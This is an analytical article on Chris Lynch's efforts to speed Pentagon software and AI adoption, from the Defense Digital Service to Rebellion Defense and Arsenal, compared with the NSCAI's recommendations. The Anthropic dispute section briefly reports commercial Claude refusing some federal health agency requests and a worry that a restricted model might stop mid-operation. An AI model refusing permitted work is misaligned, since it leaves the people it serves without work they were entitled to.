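# Chris Lynch on Military AI Adoption and Competition with China

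## Who is Chris Lynch, and what did he try to change at the Pentagon?

Chris Lynch, an American software entrepreneur, argues that the United States will lose its military lead over rivals such as China unless its best technologists agree to work on defence. He also argues that the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, must adopt software and artificial intelligence (AI) much faster than it has.

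Lynch has made this case from three positions. From 2015 to 2019 he was the first director of the Defense Digital Service (DDS), a small team of software specialists inside the Pentagon, which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025. He then co-founded Rebellion Defense, which sells software to the military, and he now runs Arsenal Collective, a venture fund for weapons makers. In each position, being believed could help him attract recruits at first, and later contracts and investors. It is therefore better to start with what his DDS team built and what became of it than with his speeches.

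### From Seattle to the Pentagon

Lynch came to defence with no family or professional ties to the military. He had worked in development at Microsoft and spent seven years as vice president of product engineering at Daptiv, a business software company, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s digital service team gets a leader*. He had also founded several start-ups, including North by Nine, a customer-experience platform that another company bought.

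Lynch entered government through the US Digital Service, a White House team that the Obama administration launched in August 2014 after the botched opening of HealthCare.gov, the federal health-insurance website. He worked there on benefits for service members, according to Defense One's *Meet the Head of the Pentagon’s Agile New Digital Team* (2015). In April 2015, Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced that the Pentagon would get its own branch of the service. The Department of Defense reported that one team was already at the Pentagon, working on the transfer of electronic health records to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Carter said he did not want to miss a good idea because "the Pentagon bureaucracy was too slow to fund something".

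Lynch later told a university class how he got the job, and the class's co-founder, Steve Blank, condensed and paraphrased his remarks (Blank, in *Technology, Innovation, and Modern War*). Several candidates waited outside the Secretary's office with proposals on paper because nobody could show a presentation on a computer. Lynch wore a hoodie, brought no slides, and pitched a "SWAT team of nerds". Carter introduced him as director that November.

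DDS recruits took a leave of absence or a sabbatical from a private employer, an arrangement that Lynch called "a tour of duty for nerds" in Garamone's (2016) *Defense Digital Service Chief Brings Private-Sector Expertise to Job*. Lynch said they stayed for one or two years in Garamone's *Defense Digital Service Emphasizes Results for Service Members*, but for six months to a year in Blank's version. They came from firms such as Google, Amazon, Shopify and Capital One, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF announces Defense Digital Service partnership*. Lynch wanted engineers who had already built and shipped a product, and he hired designers and product managers to work with them.

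By early 2019 DDS had seven groups of five to seven people, VentureBeat reported, or 35 to 49 staff in an organisation of about three million. A team that size could not rewrite much of the Pentagon's software, but it reported to the Secretary of Defense and dealt routinely with three- and four-star generals. It also drew people the civil service was failing to attract. Garamone wrote that the department had five information-technology workers over 60 for every one under 30. The obvious weakness is that people who leave after a year have to hand their work to permanent staff, who must want to keep it going.

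### Three projects

In the spring of 2016, Hack the Pentagon became the federal government's first "bug bounty", a program that pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. The Pentagon already spent billions of dollars a year on information security, but Lynch said it had focused more on its networks than on the applications running on them. Outsiders who noticed a flaw also had reason to fear prosecution for reporting it.

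The Pentagon hired HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs, and opened a limited set of public-facing systems to registered hackers for about a month. The results appear in the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*. About 1,400 people registered, and 250 sent at least one report. They found 138 genuine, distinct flaws, all of which the department's earlier tests had missed. Staff were ready to repair the flaws as reports arrived. The exercise cost $150,000, or a little under $1,100 per flaw. About half the total went to bounties.

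The department estimated that a comparable outside audit would have cost more than $1 million. Even if that estimate is several times too high, the bounty was cheap. But it worked on public websites, which are about the easiest military systems to open to strangers, so it is weak evidence about how quickly the Pentagon could put new software into an aircraft or a command post.

Cloud computing was a much bigger undertaking. A cloud provider rents out storage and computing power on demand, and AI needs a great deal of both. In 2019 Lynch complained in Defense One's *Pentagon’s Former Top Hacker Wants His Startup to Inject Some Silicon Valley* that a 16-year-old with a credit card could get computing services that almost nobody at the Defense Department could. The planned remedy was the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth up to $10 billion for a single supplier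 to provide commercial cloud services on classified and unclassified networks. Lynch's exact role in it is unclear. Defense One wrote that DDS helped the department's leaders launch JEDI, while his speaker's biography, Capital Factory's *Chris Lynch*, says he and his teams spearheaded it.

The Pentagon asked for bids in July 2018 and chose Microsoft in October 2019. By then the project was heading to court, as Jake Harrington of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recounted in *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*. Oracle alleged that Amazon had improperly influenced the requirements, and Amazon alleged that President Trump's hostility to its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, had influenced the award. The Pentagon's inspector general found no evidence of improper influence but could not determine how far the White House had been involved,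 because the White House restricted access to witnesses, according to Copp and O'Brien (2022), in *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*.

On 6 July 2021 the Pentagon cancelled JEDI. It blamed a "shifting technology environment" and a long delay, in a statement quoted in *Pentagon discards $10 billion cloud deal awarded to Microsoft, Amazon* (Nix and Capaccio, 2021). The statement did not mention the lawsuits that had caused the delay.

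The department replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability, a contract worth up to $9 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared since December 2022. It awarded the contract four years and five months after first calling for bids on JEDI. By September 2026 the department had placed about $1 billion in orders, 55% of them with Amazon, and had called for bids on a successor worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years (Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026)).

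JEDI bears out Lynch's complaint that the Pentagon takes years to get what any start-up has, but it is awkward evidence for him because a good part of the delay followed from the decision to give everything to one company. That decision gave each losing bidder a strong reason to sue. When Defense One asked Lynch about splitting the work into smaller contracts, he said complicated solutions were "a terrible idea". The department had argued that only a single supplier could keep its systems compatible, but CSIS's Harrington thought that newer software, which developers build once and run on any provider's cloud, had weakened that argument.

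The third project, underway in 2019, was to fix existing systems. DDS was reworking the program that the military uses to relocate hundreds of thousands of service members and their families every year, along with software for recruits entering boot camp. Lynch told VentureBeat that one of these systems dated from the end of the 1980s and did not support a mouse. The department had kept it in daily use for some thirty years, which suggests that replacing old software was a bigger problem than inventing new software. Later in 2019, the Department of Defense listed easier moves for military families among DDS's results, but this is the department's description of its own team's work and gives little indication of how much easier the moves became.

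DDS lasted about ten years. In April 2025 nearly all of its remaining 14 staff resigned, and it was due to close by 1 May, according to SOFX's *Pentagon Defense Digital Service to Shut Down as Entire Staff Resigns* (2025). The staff had clashed with the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. DDS's director, Jennifer Hay, had expected Musk's team to ask hers for help, but it largely ignored them. "Either we die quickly or we die slowly," she said, according to The Daily Beast's *Elite Pentagon Unit Resigns En Masse After Clashing With DOGE*, which cited Politico. DDS's strength was its access to the people in charge, so it was always vulnerable to a change in leadership. A Pentagon spokesperson suggested that the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would take over the work (Republic World's *Pentagon Innovation Unit Collapses as Staff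 Resigns Due to DOGE*).

### Why the Pentagon bought software slowly

During Lynch's years there, the Pentagon bought most software much as it bought ships and aircraft. Officials wrote down what a system had to do, then sought money for it in a budget they began planning roughly two years before they could spend it. A contractor started building to those requirements only after that. Software and its users' needs change a lot in that time, unlike a warship's purpose, so a contractor could meet every requirement and still deliver something out of date.

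Updating was slow for a related reason. The Army, for example, used to hand its software programs to separate organisations for upkeep, as if development had ended. It decided to stop only in 2023, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Newsletter 6.2.2023* (2023). Nand Mulchandani, then chief technology officer of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described another cause to Blank's class. He said each program ran separately on its own underlying systems, so the tenth cost as much to build as the first.

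Lynch learned about the buying rules mostly after he left government and had to sell under them. A commercial software firm can take a customer's credit card and earn money on day one. A firm selling to the Pentagon needs to know the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs purchases across the government, the DoD 5000 series, which is the department's own instructions for running a programme, and when it can use an Other Transaction Authority, a legal power to make agreements outside many of the usual rules. The firm must also find funding. Lynch told Blank's class that the officer who wants an AI tool often has no budget, and that the official who has one must still find a contracting office to make the purchase.

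Long-established suppliers have an advantage, Lynch said, because their staff have often held the current buyers' jobs and know everyone. They also tell buyers that they can already do whatever a newcomer offers, and a buyer without technical knowledge cannot easily tell who is bluffing. Blank added that the department had awarded the $106 million contract for its shared AI development platform to Deloitte Consulting.

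Lynch was competing with these suppliers when he complained about them, so his account needs support from elsewhere. Mulchandani described the same stagnation from the inside, and Carter was worrying about slow funding before Lynch arrived. Neither shows that every rule is wasteful, since the right to challenge an award delayed JEDI for years but also protects a small newcomer when an official favours an old friend.

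### Google and Project Maven

Lynch needed engineers as well as contracts, and in 2018 thousands of Google employees, engineers among them, signed a letter protesting against the company's work on Project Maven. The Pentagon had begun the programme in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google supplied image-recognition technology for it. After the protest, which followed public disclosure of Google's role, the company chose not to renew the contract and adopted a policy against building autonomous weapons. Others in the industry disagreed. Matt Zeiler, chief executive of Clarifai, a smaller computer-vision company that also worked on Maven, called taking part a responsibility of leading AI firms.

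In early 2019, while he was still recruiting for DDS, Lynch told VentureBeat that engineers who stay away from military work do not decide whether governments will use these technologies. "They're simply making a decision to not help the United States," he said, adding that they might leave it with far worse tools. He said they also give up their say in how the military uses the technology, because somebody who knows nothing about it will then decide.

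Lynch's prediction that refusal would not stop the work has held up fairly well. Maven went on without Google and later grew into a wider targeting system. His point about influence is more doubtful. The Google protesters got a large company to change its policy by refusing, which is influence of a kind, while the influence Lynch promised insiders depended on a Secretary of Defense who would listen. Neither point answers someone who objects to taking part in killing at all, since that person can accept that the weapon will exist anyway and still decline to build it.

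### Rebellion Defense and Arsenal

Lynch left DDS in April 2019 and founded Rebellion Defense that year with Nicole Camarillo and Oliver Lewis. Former Google chairman Eric Schmidt was among the investors. Lynch wanted to continue the DDS mission at a scale he thought impossible inside the department. Rebellion would pay for its own product development and choose what to build, without waiting for the Pentagon to write a requirement.

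By September 2021 investors valued Rebellion at $1 billion, according to Nextgov's *Defense Tech Startup Led by Former Government Leaders Reaches $1 Billion Valuation* (2021). Forbes had reported that the company was working on a contract linked to Maven. Lynch would not talk about customers or uses, but he confirmed that he and his staff met monthly to discuss what kinds of projects they would refuse. So he accepted that technologists may turn down some military work, provided they already work in the defense industry.

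Rebellion later ran into difficulties, which Patja, McBrien and Guyer (2022) discussed in *The Dangerous Mess at a Defense Tech Startup* after critical reporting by Vox. Lynch had stopped leading the company by the end of 2023. On 18 December that year, Rebellion Defense (2023) named Ben FitzGerald as chief executive from 1 January 2024. He replaced Barry Sowerine, an interim chief who had already taken the company through a restructuring. Lynch most likely left earlier in 2023, though the month is unclear. Some biographies, such as FedScoop's *Chris Lynch*, still call him chief executive.

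By August 2026 Lynch was managing partner of Arsenal Collective. Organisers said his conference talk on 27 August would end with the announcement of a "newly launched Arsenal Fund" (Capital Factory's *Reloading the Arsenal*). The fund backs young companies that make products such as autonomous vessels, small air-to-air missiles and drone interceptors, according to Arsenal's *Ensuring Our Warfighter Has the Unfair Advantage in Any Conflict*. Lynch had some hardware experience from his last full year at DDS, when the team built a portable radio device to stop drones from dropping grenades on soldiers.

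## What does Lynch say the United States must do to stay ahead?

Lynch made different parts of his argument in two interviews, a guest lecture and an op-ed between 2019 and 2022. Roughly, he argues that the United States must get its best technologists to work on defence, and that the Pentagon must give them modern infrastructure to build on. He says other governments will build military AI whatever American engineers decide, and the countries that lead will set the rules for its use. Without these changes, he argues, the United States will lose its advantage and much of its say over those rules. In his view, the quality of American military AI depends on who builds it, and many of the best engineers work on something else. He adds that even good software does little for a military unit that cannot run it, connect it to other systems or update it.

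Lynch does not name China in any of these statements, though he probably had it in mind, among others. In early 2019, VentureBeat's reporter wrote of an "AI arms race" and brought up China and Russia, while Lynch spoke of "other governments". In October 2020 he warned students about countries "who do not share your beliefs", and in 2022 he wrote of "adversaries".

Lynch's warnings are conditional, and he did not predict that China would win. He warns that if engineers stay away, the Pentagon may end up with far worse tools, and that if it does not become faster than its adversaries, it will lose its advantage. Conditional warnings are easier to defend than a flat prediction but harder to test, because if America keeps its lead, Lynch can say that it followed his advice.

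### Software that keeps up with an enemy

Lynch made the most concrete part of his case in 2022, when he was still running Rebellion. In *Defense software requires infrastructure too*, he argued that military software needs infrastructure just as a new town does. He began with what he called unlimited computing power and data storage, which the Pentagon had planned to get through JEDI, a cloud contract it later cancelled.

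Lynch also wanted the Pentagon to require open interfaces from every supplier. An application programming interface, or API, is a set of commands that one program uses to exchange data with another. If an aircraft's maker opens its interface, a small company can add a better image-recognition program without the maker's help. Otherwise, the Pentagon has to go back to the maker for every addition and has little power to bargain over the price. Lynch's example was the F-35 fighter, to which outside contractors find it very hard to add anything. He had some direct knowledge of the F-35 because DDS had given technical advice on it, but open interfaces would also benefit outside firms like Rebellion.

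Lynch also wanted systems that keep working without a network and exchange data again when the connection returns. A program that relies on a distant data centre stops working high in the mountains, in the middle of the Pacific, or wherever an enemy is jamming signals. This requirement conflicts somewhat with his demand for unlimited computing, since a patrol or a small boat can only use the computing power it carries. Units at the front would often have to use smaller and less capable AI models than headquarters does.

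Finally, Lynch wanted software that engineers can update every day, or every hour if necessary. If updating a fighter jet's software takes 12 to 18 months, he wrote, "that's not going to be effective on the battlefield". He did not name an aircraft for that figure.

Suppose an enemy changes its radar signals so that the jet's software no longer recognises them, and American engineers write a fix in two weeks. With daily updates, pilots get the fix about 15 days after the change. With the slow update Lynch describes, they wait at least another year. If the enemy changes its signals every three months, it will change them at least four more times before the first fix arrives, which may make that fix useless.

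In the slow case, almost all the delay comes after the engineers have finished. Better engineers might write the fix in one week instead of two, but the pilots would still wait more than a year. Based on Lynch's figure, recruiting talented engineers does little good until the Pentagon can deliver what they build.

The op-ed makes this comparison without discussing testing. A faulty phone update annoys customers, but a fault in a jet's flight controls can kill the pilot, and a daily update could spread that fault to the whole fleet overnight. Some of those 12 to 18 months presumably go to necessary checks. Daily updates make more sense for a list of enemy radar signals than for flight-control software.

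### "Show up"

Lynch bases his case for recruiting on who will build military technology. He told Defense One in September 2019 that the people who build what the Pentagon relies on in five or even 20 years may never serve in the military or work for the government, and that it was not clear whom the department could turn to for AI. Engineers who would not enlist or join the civil service could still do a short tour at DDS or work for a company like his.

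A year later, according to Blank's condensed paraphrase of his remarks to a Stanford class, Lynch gave countries the same warning he had given engineers, that those who stay away give up their say. He argued that if states with other values lead in military AI and deploy it, their practice "becomes the norm".

Google's employees showed in 2018 that refusing to take part can change a company's policy. It is harder to judge whether taking part brings influence, but a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is a good test. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Throughout, Anthropic's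 terms for the Pentagon prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Its chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, but said today's AI was not reliable enough for them. He had offered to work with the department on reliability, and it had not accepted. He also said the law on surveillance had fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture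 of anyone's life.

The Pentagon argued that the law should set the limits and that suppliers should not add their own. Officials said the military was already barred from doing the two things in dispute, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities as Anthropic sues Trump*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that the department had many other suppliers and none would ever hold a veto over it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, said a company may turn down military business but should not become part of military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war.

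There was also a practical worry that an AI model with too many restrictions might stop working in the middle of an operation. The court record contains evidence for and against this. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency. But the military used a different version, and Anthropic's two limits on it existed only in the contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

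On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence work. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, though she noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. But in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

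Anthropic's stand did not stop the Pentagon from using AI, which supports Lynch. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). But having three possible replacements weakens his claim that refusal leaves the country with far worse tools. That claim might hold if the whole profession refused, but it holds much less well if only one company or engineer does.

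The dispute does more to undermine his promise that taking part brings influence. Anthropic took part early and on a large scale, and Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". But the company's two limits lasted only until the Pentagon decided it no longer wanted them. Taking part did bring some influence, as it had for DDS, but only as long as the Pentagon tolerated it.

Lynch could fairly reply that a government engineer advising a general differs from a company writing limits into a contract. But that does not settle who should decide when technologists and the military disagree. In 2020 he wanted technologists to set boundaries "that we as a nation are comfortable with", and the Pentagon and Anthropic each believed they were defending such boundaries.

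His claim about countries has a similar gap, because staying ahead of rivals might stop them from writing the rules but does not determine what the American rules will be. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". If the United States leads in military AI on those terms, the norm it sets will be whatever American law permits, which may be well short of what Lynch's engineers believe in.

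### Did Rebellion build faster?

At Rebellion, Lynch could try out his ideas with private money. In 2019 he hoped to build products "an order of magnitude faster" than the Pentagon was used to, and to show results within one to three months, when the department often expected to wait years. By 2021 investors had put in more than $150 million and valued the company at $1.15 billion.

As of December 2022, three and a half years after its founding, Rebellion had won only about $5.5 million in public US military contracts that year, according to Vox's *Inside the chaos at Washington’s most connected military tech startup*. Jonathan Guyer interviewed seven former employees for the article. The contracts came to roughly $18,000 for each of the 300 or so staff Rebellion had in September, far less than a software engineer's salary. Contracting experts told Vox that a company would eventually need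 about $100 million of government work to justify a valuation like Rebellion's. The $5.5 million excludes any secret contracts and foreign customers. Rebellion said that all its products had paying customers, but did not name them.

The individual contracts were small, and several went badly:

| Work | Value | What happened, according to Vox |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing captured enemy material, such as phone data, for Project Maven | $700,000 | Rebellion stopped the work, two former employees said. The company would not comment on specific contracts |
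| Colouring satellite images so that AI can label them more easily, related to Maven | $650,000 | Still under way in late 2022 |
| Similar work for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | $600,000 | The experiment failed and the Pentagon ended the contract, a former senior official said. Rebellion disputed this |
| Modernising surveillance systems for US Special Operations Command | $633,600 | A small share of a contract involving many firms |

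The first of these is the most telling, because Rebellion had described itself to investors as "an unconstrained 'Project Maven'". It promised to spend five or six times what the subcontract paid (about $3.5 million to $4.2 million) in the hope of winning more work across the government. Former employees said its developers then became frustrated with the terms and with how much data they could get. Rebellion could not get access to the military's data by spending its own money, although Lynch had said a company free to fund its own products could move faster than the department.

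Some former employees blamed the products. Two said the products were still not ready for the market, and one engineer said the company did not really have any AI products. Two also said the military was not using any of the company's products in the field. Rebellion denied this and called its technology "proven". Three former employees said one product, a cybersecurity tool called Nova, did work, and the Air Force, Special Operations Command and the Naval Postgraduate School had bought licences for it. Sources also claimed staff had shared classified material on unsecured systems, while the company said it "strictly complies" with the rules. Most of the critics were anonymous and had left the company, some perhaps unhappily, so the contract figures deserve more weight than their criticism.

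A former Rebellion employee said that staff had asked for a pledge not to sell to law enforcement or Saudi Arabia, and that management would not take a firm stance. Rebellion answered Vox's questions about ethics by pointing to a page of principles on its website. If the former employee's account is right, engineers who had followed Lynch's call to "show up" had trouble getting a clear limit even from him.

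Rebellion was probably a weak company with a slow customer, but the Pentagon's slowness cannot explain everything, because other companies won more work under the same buying rules. In the same year, BigBear, an AI company with similar funding, had about $16 million in Pentagon work, nearly three times as much as Rebellion, and Two Six Technologies, another software firm, had about $105 million.

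Start-ups in general have still found it hard to sell to the Pentagon. *The Buyer Changed* (Wandzilak, 2026) cites a Fortune report that the 15 most highly valued defence start-ups together received less than 1% of the department's contract spending. But in March 2026 the Army gave one start-up, the weapons maker Anduril, an agreement worth up to $20 billion, which replaced about 120 separate contracts. Wandzilak's firm sells investments in this field and so has a reason to be optimistic, but the award shows that a nine-year-old company can win a very large order under the rules that Lynch complained about.

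Lynch seems to have learned from all this. The advice for founders on The Briefing Room, a podcast he appeared on after joining Arsenal, included avoiding "theatre", finding the officials who control budgets, and choosing the right time to team up with large contractors. In 2020 he had described those contractors mainly as an obstacle.

### From software to missiles

By contrast, Arsenal Collective, the venture fund that Lynch now runs, argues that modern wars use up munitions faster than American factories can replace them, and that decades of underinvestment have left those factories in poor shape. It says that America's adversaries, again without naming any, improve their weapons quickly, draw on commercial industry and produce on a huge scale with state support. Its remedy is to back new companies that can make weapons cheaply and in quantity. One of them, XP Aerospace, is building an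 air-to-air missile that Arsenal says is half the size of existing ones and costs a third as much, so that a jet can carry four times as many.

Many others share Lynch's worry. People in the defence industry told Fischer (2026), writing in The Free Press, that the United States could run out of weapons in wartime. The organisers of Lynch's August 2026 talk also claimed on his behalf that weapons are "underfunded", which is more doubtful. Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) reports that defence start-ups raised $14.6 billion in the first five months of 2026, compared with a record $9.6 billion in all of 2025. That is more than three and a half times the 2025 monthly rate. Much of the excitement was about very large funding rounds for established companies, including Saronic, an autonomous boat maker that Arsenal also backs. Investors as a whole are not neglecting the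 field, though the younger companies that Arsenal looks for may still be short of money.

Lynch's new case partly extends his old one. He still thinks the side that can change its equipment fastest will have the advantage, and several of Arsenal's companies depend heavily on software. Union, for example, plans a network of factories that use software to switch production when demand jumps, so the country would need to store fewer finished weapons.

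Lynch has also changed his mind about what is holding the country back, or at least about what to stress. In 2019 he said that Rebellion was a software company and "not a defense contractor", and in 2022 he complained that aircraft carriers got the attention while the software behind them did not. Now he wants money for missiles and factories. These positions are compatible, since a military can lack both software and weapons, but each remedy has matched what Lynch was offering at the time, first software and then investment in weapons. The wars in Ukraine and Iran may also have influenced him, since they have made munitions a much more urgent subject than in 2019.

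Faster software will not make up for a slow factory, and Arsenal's companies have much to prove in manufacturing. Once a missile maker has delivered a few thousand missiles, it cannot correct a design fault overnight, as a software company can. Washingtonian (2026) asked whether start-ups can manufacture weapons at scale, and how the government should handle conflicts of interest when former officials, of whom Lynch is one, invest in firms that want its contracts.

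## How close are his views to those of Eric Schmidt and the national AI commission?

Lynch and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who invested in Rebellion, say almost the same things about software. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Schmidt chaired, shared Lynch's worries about talent and slow purchasing. But it asked for much more than Lynch has, specified dates and sums of money, and took more care over testing and weapons.

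### The commission and its 2025 deadline

Congress created the NSCAI in August 2018 to advise it and the president on AI and national security. Congressional committees nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners and cabinet secretaries nominated the other three, according to the NSCAI's list. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. The members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google.

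The commissioners released their final report on 1 March 2021. Marine Corps Times (2021) reported that it ran to 756 pages and made hundreds of recommendations. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and described China as an equal in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications. In the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade "if current trends do not change". They also warned that American forces could lose their technical advantage over the same period unless they adopted AI faster.

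Both warnings are conditional, like Lynch's, but the commission's are somewhat easier to test because it named the rival and gave a time frame.

The commission also set a 2025 deadline for the Pentagon to be "AI-ready." NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defines this as a force whose members have basic digital skills and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The definition doesn't specify how many people need the skills or how often they must use AI, and the commission told the Pentagon to set its own performance goals by the end of 2021.

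The Pentagon probably missed the target, though nobody can say precisely by how much. In March 2025 a different expert commission concluded that the department still lacked "sufficient software expertise" and needed training at every level, according to Axios' *The Pentagon's software-hardware tug of war* (2025). Among other things, the NSCAI had wanted a digitally literate workforce in place by then.

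### Talent, infrastructure and buying

Lynch and the commission agree most about technical talent. The commissioners called the shortage of technical staff the greatest obstacle to meeting the 2025 deadline. In NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government*, they argued that engineers stayed away less because of low pay than because they believed, too often correctly, that a government job would not give them meaningful work or modern tools.

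The commission supported this finding by citing discussions its staff held in May 2019 with DDS and with the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory panel that Schmidt also chaired. This is a documented but weak link between Lynch's old team and the report. Lynch had left DDS the month before, and the footnote does not name him. There is no comparable evidence that he himself influenced the report, or that the report influenced his 2022 op-ed, which made some of the same points a year later.

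The commission's remedies were quite different from Lynch's. He brought in experienced engineers for a year or two at a time, while the commissioners wanted permanent institutions and wrote that it was no time to add "a few new positions" for Silicon Valley technologists. Each major agency would have a Digital Corps, a career track for technologists modelled on the Army's Medical Corps. People with other jobs could join a civilian reserve and work for the government at least 38 days a year. A new Digital Service Academy would train students, who would then owe five years of civilian service, according to Federal News Network.

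The academy could have done almost nothing to help meet the commission's own deadline. Even if the first students had enrolled in the autumn of 2021, six months after the report, they would not have finished their four-year degrees until 2025.

However, the commissioners' reason for building an academy is a fair challenge to Lynch. They argued that the government could not end the shortage by recruiting, because in 2020 the country had more than 430,000 open computing jobs and only 71,000 new computer science graduates. Those figures overstate the problem, since many programmers studied something else and many openings go to people changing jobs. But when Lynch persuades an engineer to leave Google for the Pentagon, the country has no more engineers than before. His approach helps if defence is a better use of that engineer's time, as he believes.

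The commission also rejected the idea that officials should manage projects and leave all the programming to contractors. It argued that officials who cannot build software eventually cannot judge what a contractor is selling them. Lynch made a similar complaint about buyers who could not tell which supplier was bluffing, though since 2019 he has responded by starting and funding companies.

The commission wanted one digital foundation for the whole Defense Department and a secure network with open standards, so that any military service could connect its AI applications. Lynch applied the same idea to individual suppliers by demanding open interfaces, and he was more specific than the commission about equipment that has to work without a connection. The commission also called for faster purchasing, budgeting and oversight, and it went further than Lynch by telling the Pentagon to get rid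 of weapons poorly suited to war with AI.

Much of the spending the commission proposed was for things outside Lynch's argument. It wanted to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Schmidt and Work put the cost of expanding federal AI research at $40 billion, which they called a "modest down payment", and suggested perhaps $35 billion more for American chip factories. They pointed out that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. Better software buying would not protect the Pentagon from losing that supply.

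### Weapons, nuclear launch and testing

Lynch spoke in 2020 of boundaries that the nation could be comfortable with, and the commission proposed some, though it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* argues that such weapons can comply with the laws of war if engineers design and test them properly and a human commander authorises their use. The commissioners also thought that nobody could yet verify whether a country was obeying limits on the weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* reports that they thought a treaty would deny the weapons to the United States and its allies.

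Human authorisation may give less control over an autonomous weapon than it seems to. A contributor to Just Security objected that the person who launches such a weapon does not choose the specific target, and that the commission should have examined the danger to civilians more closely. A commander could approve sending a drone into an area without knowing whom it will hit. The commission's position therefore does not rule out the kind of weapons that Anthropic refused to support in 2026.

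The commission was much stricter about nuclear weapons. It wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans can authorise their use, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. AI could still help detect an incoming attack. The commission admitted that nobody could check whether the other countries kept such a promise, but a government that is fairly confident its rivals have not automated their launch decisions has less reason to automate its own. The commissioners saw China as a rival to beat, but they also wanted regular talks with it about how AI might cause a crisis to escalate. Lynch has mostly spoken about outpacing rivals.

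The biggest difference is over testing, which Lynch's op-ed on daily updates did not discuss. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* says that the usual methods of testing military systems are not good enough for AI and that the government needs "an entirely new type" of testing. An engineer can check that ordinary software gives the right answer to a known input. But an image-recognition program might identify 10,000 test pictures of tanks correctly and then fail when there is snow on the ground, and its developers may not know in advance where it will fail. The commission wanted testing to continue while a system is in use. It also wanted every armed service and major security agency to have a full-time senior official for responsible AI.

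This advice fits awkwardly with other parts of the report. The commissioners also judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure safe and reliable autonomous weapons. Even if those procedures are sound and only need better tests, they cannot ensure much if the tests do not exist yet. A deadline less than five years away also gave the Pentagon a reason to go ahead without the tests.

### Schmidt before and after the commission

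Schmidt had been making Lynch's argument since at least April 2018, when he appeared before the House Armed Services Committee. In *Statement of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, Schmidt (2018) wrote that the Pentagon had "an innovation adoption problem" rather than an innovation problem. He thought its people had plenty of good ideas that the rules stopped them from using.

Lynch also answered officials who defend slow purchasing as the safe choice. He argued that the Pentagon already takes enormous risks but shifts them from headquarters to the battlefield, where soldiers wait years for current technology. This is a good argument against delay for its own sake, but it is weaker for AI that nobody knows how to test, because buying it quickly also puts soldiers at risk.

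Schmidt's ten principles for military software included abundant computing and storage, constant upgrades, and access to each system's source code or interfaces. Lynch asked for similar things four years later. Another of Schmidt's principles, which fills the gap in Lynch's op-ed, was that the Pentagon should automate its tests and run them while engineers are still writing the software, so that checking an update would not add months at the end. Schmidt also wanted to loosen the "color of money" rules, under which Congress provides money for separate purposes and officials cannot easily move it from one to another. A team whose software moves from experiment to daily use and back within a few months may not have the right kind of money for each stage.

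In the same statement, Schmidt praised DDS for bringing top technical talent into the department. Guyer reported in The American Prospect that Schmidt told Congress that month that DDS should grow to hundreds of people. A year later, it had at most about 50.

Schmidt had more success with a central office for AI. The Defense Innovation Board proposed one in 2016, and the Pentagon set up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018. Jack Shanahan, the general who first led it, told Guyer that Schmidt was "a mentor to us".

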